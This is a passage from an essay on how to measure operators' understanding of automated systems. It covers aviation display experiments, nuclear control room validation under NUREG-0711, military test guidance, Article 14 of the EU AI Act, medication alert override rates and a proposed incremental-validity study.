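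Donmez and colleagues advise judging a set of measures together, because collecting one can interfere with another. For example, freezing the simulation to ask questions makes that session's performance scores harder to trust. They note that no single set is best for every study. Their criteria have no weights, so a researcher still has to decide how much extra information justifies an extra day in the simulator.

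### Picking the better of two displays

A measure can improve a choice only if some possible result would change that choice. The designer of the vehicle task's display already knows that high transparency raised the share of correct choices by about four and a half percentage points. She would go back to the old display only if a test of understanding gave a very bad result. She can save the cost of that test when the outcome scores clearly favour one display and the errors made in testing resemble those in service.

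An experiment with 24 US Army aviators shows how this works with more measures. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had each aviator do several computer tasks at once, with automation that adjusted to the aviator's estimated workload. The display was either transparent, showing the automation's state and reasons, or opaque. In some sessions the aviators decided whether to hand over a task, and in others the system forced the handover.

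The transparent display increased the aviators' workload, which the researchers had expected it to reduce, and made them less efficient at multitasking and monitoring. The aviators also showed better comprehension and projection with the opaque display. Performance, workload and awareness all favoured it, so a designer choosing between the two didn't need the awareness scores. She still needed some measurement, because she would have chosen the wrong display if she had relied on the theory that transparency improves understanding.

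The awareness scores were more useful for choosing how to hand over tasks. Voluntary handovers helped aviators keep their comprehension through the change, and they had a larger effect than the display did. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers and displays that are opaque by default, with transparency on demand or in selected phases of flight. Their evidence comes from desktop tasks, so a designer should repeat the comparison in a flight simulator before removing explanations from a cockpit.

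A test of understanding is more useful when two displays have similar outcome scores, or when the automation rarely fails during the session. A dozen questions afterward may then show, with little extra effort, which display gives operators a better understanding. Asking questions during the task takes more effort, because the designer needs extra participants to provide outcome scores unaffected by the questions.

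### Explaining why one display is better

Someone who wants an explanation has more reason to use probes. *Integrating Situation Awareness Assessment Into Test and Evaluation* (Bolstad and Cuevas, 2010) describes a simulated exercise that tested a new layout for an army brigade's command. The exercise was judged a success overall, but answers to SAGAT questions indicated that the deputy commander, who was stationed away from the commander, had not been able to develop the same awareness. The answers pointed to a specific change in the layout that the outcome alone gave no reason to make.

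The example doesn't show that the layout would ever have caused a failure. Both authors worked for SA Technologies, Endsley's company, so they had a professional interest in the method, but they recommend using performance measures together with direct tests of awareness.

In a team, the pattern of wrong answers can also help identify the right remedy. Bolstad and Cuevas distinguish cases where one member is wrong, both give the same wrong answer, or both are wrong in different ways. If two people give the same wrong answer, they may have read the same misleading display. If only one is wrong, the information may not have passed between them. These problems need different remedies, but the team's outcome score could be equally low in both cases.

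Even good probes don't prove that understanding caused an improvement. A new display might raise both understanding and accuracy, with the gain in accuracy coming entirely from easier arithmetic. A researcher can test this by changing understanding without changing the display. In the vehicle task, she could teach half of the students which situations tend to make the Recommender fail and give the others an equally long lesson on something else. If the lesson on failures helps users of the old display catch more errors, understanding is probably part of the explanation. This test requires a second manipulation and more participants, so a designer with a deadline can reasonably skip it.

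### Approving a control room

Nuclear power has unusually detailed official guidance on this subject. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to review the human factors side of plant designs. A companion guide to control room displays by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refers reviewers to that revision.

Before the plant opens, the company applying for approval has representative operators work through normal operations and accidents on a simulator that closely reproduces the control room. The NRC expects it to measure five things:

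- how the plant performs
- how the operators perform their tasks
- situation awareness
- workload
- physical factors, such as whether operators can see the displays and reach the controls

NUREG-0711 defines situation awareness as how closely the operators' understanding of the plant's condition matches its actual condition. A measure of it covers whether operators know what the automation is doing only if the company writes questions about that.

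The company must also label each measure as pass/fail or diagnostic. Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is acceptable, and the company must resolve any problem they reveal before the design is accepted. Diagnostic measures help explain errors. A company could therefore use situation awareness only as a diagnostic measure. A poor score would then require analysis, but would not automatically delay approval if the crews had kept the plant safe.

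This division of labour is sensible if the crews face enough failures. If the failures are independent, a tester who wants to be 95 percent confident that crews mishandle fewer than one in ten has to see them handle 29 in a row correctly. Real validations can be much smaller. When Idaho National Laboratory helped validate a digital control system for a power plant, the participants were two supervisors and two reactor operators. The researchers measured task performance, situation awareness and workload, and experts watched for problems with the displays.

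Awareness scores from four people are also imprecise, but a single wrong answer can be worth acting on. If an operator doesn't know which sensor a safety system depends on, the company should find out why, even if she passed every scenario. The fault may be in the manual, which every other crew also uses.

The NRC also wants the company to show that the measures are valid, reliable, sensitive, objective and unobtrusive, and to explain the source of each passing score. That source might be an engineering requirement, an existing system, a group of earlier systems or expert judgement. An engineering analysis can show how soon an operator must close a valve. It is much harder to derive how many awareness questions she must answer correctly, so a passing score for awareness will usually rest on comparison with other systems or on expert judgement.

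If two measures of the same thing, such as a questionnaire and an observer's rating, give different results, the company should find out why. The NRC's *Workload, Situation Awareness, and Teamwork* (2015) provides a catalogue of measures and a tool that lists possible concerns, to help staff judge what companies propose. In its worked example, a company plans to give operators an awareness questionnaire after the task. The reviewer enters the plan into the tool and gets a list of questions to send to the company.

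None of this guidance is legally binding. A binding rule for newer reactors, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, requires designs to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles", which leaves the choice of measures open. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) explains that NUREG-0711 was meant for large light-water reactors, and lets staff fit the review to the risks of other designs, some of which may run with little or no human monitoring. Operators who rarely act produce few outcomes to score, which makes a test of understanding more attractive, but their understanding also matters less if the plant stays safe whatever they do.

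### Military systems and the EU AI Act

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Testers can learn a lot about calibrated trust from operators' choices, so this goal alone doesn't require them to test understanding. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions.

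In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses give more specific advice, though it is not official policy. They warn against assuming that operators have good awareness because they perform well, and they recommend matching the measure to the system's purpose. If a system is meant to improve awareness, as most command systems are, testers should use objective measures and compare operators' awareness with that of people using the old system. If a system might affect awareness but isn't designed to improve it, established self-ratings may be enough.

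That second recommendation saves money but is risky, because automation that isn't meant to improve awareness may reduce it without operators noticing. The researchers propose asking questions in separate exercises, which would take less than a day and could involve only some of the participants. That effort seems reasonable for a system whose errors could kill people.

In its 2022 report, the National Academies committee wrote that people's awareness of an AI system's status, performance and information is widely recognised as critical for overseeing it. But the committee was setting a research agenda, not approval requirements, and it listed ways of improving this awareness as a research gap. It also noted that objective measures are much better developed for situation awareness than for mental models shared by a team. An official who wants evidence soon should therefore ask operators about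 specific facts instead of trying to map everything they believe.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to making understanding a legal requirement. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", as far as appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard it, and stop the system.

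Article 14 treats understanding a system as separate from having the power to overrule it, and a provider can't show both with accuracy figures and acceptance rates. The article requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system, but it sets no test of whether they do. One provider might offer a clear manual as evidence, while another might show that 50 overseers could say when the system fails. The second is much better evidence, because giving people a manual, like showing them bar charts on a screen, doesn't prove that they understood it.

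Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 doesn't specify what counts as evidence, but a standard could.

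### Watching a system in service

Once a system is in use, acceptance is often the easiest thing to measure because the software already records it. Hospitals have long done this with drug alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, a program may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. The override rate is the share of alerts that doctors don't accept.

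Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 such alerts. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 53 percent of them. That figure doesn't show whether the prescribers were careless or the alerts were poor, so the researchers reviewed patients' records for a sample of the overrides and judged whether each one was appropriate. About half were, but the share varied enormously:

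| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

A hospital that tracked only override rates would have thought these two types of alert had the same problem. If the samples were representative, prescribers wrongly overrode about 6 percent of allergy alerts and 69 percent of kidney alerts. The hospital needed to reduce the number of pointless allergy alerts and find out why prescribers were ignoring good advice in the kidney alerts.

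This is strong evidence that an acceptance rate needs to be paired with another measure, but that measure need not test understanding. The reviewers judged the quality of decisions, which is an outcome. They couldn't tell from the records whether a prescriber had misunderstood a kidney alert or dismissed it unread after dozens of poor ones. Asking the prescribers a few questions might have shown which. Reviewing only overrides also misses doctors who follow a mistaken alert, so a hospital should sample accepted alerts too. Reviewing 100 cases of one type gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 92 percent from 12 percent.

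An acceptance rate can also stay the same while a system becomes more dangerous. Carl accepts everything the Recommender suggests. If its reliability falls from 99 to 95 percent, his acceptance rate stays at 100 percent while he lets through five times as many errors. The owner has to check a sample of the recommendations for errors, particularly after an update.

For nuclear plants, the NRC asks for a programme that starts when the plant first loads its fuel and detects declining performance before it threatens safety. Plants don't have to repeat the whole validation. They can use the simulator sessions that operators attend for training, concentrate on the actions that matter most for safety, and look for the cause of any decline. These sessions are also a good time to ask operators about the automation, because the crew is away from the real controls and a pause endangers nobody. The main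 work is writing the questions and updating them when the system changes.

### A study that would measure the gain

This advice would be firmer if researchers knew how much a test of understanding adds to ordinary scores. In a 1999 study of air traffic controllers, Durso and colleagues tested what awareness adds to workload, but not what it adds to earlier outcomes. A study of 300 students using the vehicle task could answer the question more directly.

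1. The researchers write 12 questions before the study starts. Four concern conditions on the map and eight concern the Recommender, such as what it left out or what would change its advice. They decide in advance that the score on those eight will be the measure of understanding.
2. They randomly assign 200 students to answer the questions and 100 to work without interruption.
3. Everyone completes 200 ordinary missions. The Recommender is wrong on ten of them, each time because it leaves out a condition. In the first group, the screen goes blank after 12 randomly chosen missions and the student answers one question.
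4. A week later, everyone completes 100 missions without questions. The Recommender is now wrong on 20, and some of its errors are of a new kind, such as using the wrong weight for fuel. The researchers calculate each student's d′, so that nobody can get a good score by rejecting everything.
5. They compare the two groups' decisions in both sessions. If the students who answered questions did better or worse, the questions probably affected them. With these numbers, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.
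6. Among the 200 students who answered questions, the researchers predict later d′ twice, first from ordinary decisions alone and then with understanding added:

later d′ = a + b₁ × hit rate + b₂ × correct rejection rate

later d′ = a + b₁ × hit rate + b₂ × correct rejection rate + b₃ × understanding

The Recommender has the same reliability for everyone, so the hit rate and correct rejection rate contain all the information in the outcome score and the acceptance rate. A regression finds the values of a and b that make each equation fit best. R² is the share of the variation in later d′ that an equation explains, and the incremental validity of the test is the difference:

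gain = R² of the second equation − R² of the first

Suppose the first equation explains 12 percent of the variation and the second 17 percent, a gain of 5 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain the gain, the researchers calculate F = gain × (n − k − 1) / (1 − R² of the second equation), where n is the number of students and k is the number of predictors in the second equation. Here F is 0.05 × 196 / 0.83, or 11.8, well above the 3.9 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level.

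R² never falls when a researcher adds a predictor, and even a useless one would raise it by about half a percentage point here on average, so the researchers should check the equations on new students. The study also has to be large. With 200 students and a first equation that explains 10 percent of the variance, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of about 3.4 points. If ordinary decisions were much better predictors and understanding added only 1.8 points, as in the earlier example with correlations of .5 and .26, the researchers would need about 320 students for the same chance.

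A gain would not necessarily refute premise 2 (any understanding that affects action shows in outcomes). Ten errors give only a rough estimate of how well a student catches errors, so the questions might help simply because they are a second rough measure of the same ability. A supporter of the outcome-only argument could say that a longer outcome test would have done as well. The researchers could test this by giving another group 50 errors in the first session and seeing whether the gain shrinks.

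For a tester, the extra time a longer test takes matters more than this theoretical point. Twelve questions at 15 seconds each take three minutes. In that time, a student could complete about seven more missions, which at 95 percent reliability would contain a third of an error on average. Running more missions may be the better use of the time if the tester can plant errors freely. The questions are probably more useful if planted errors make operators unusually watchful, or if she can't think of the right errors to plant.

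Nobody can recruit 200 licensed nuclear crews for such a study. But plants could pool several years of records from their regular simulator training, including crews' answers to a few standard questions and how each crew handled later faults. Researchers could then run the same two regressions on licensed crews, whose understanding matters most.
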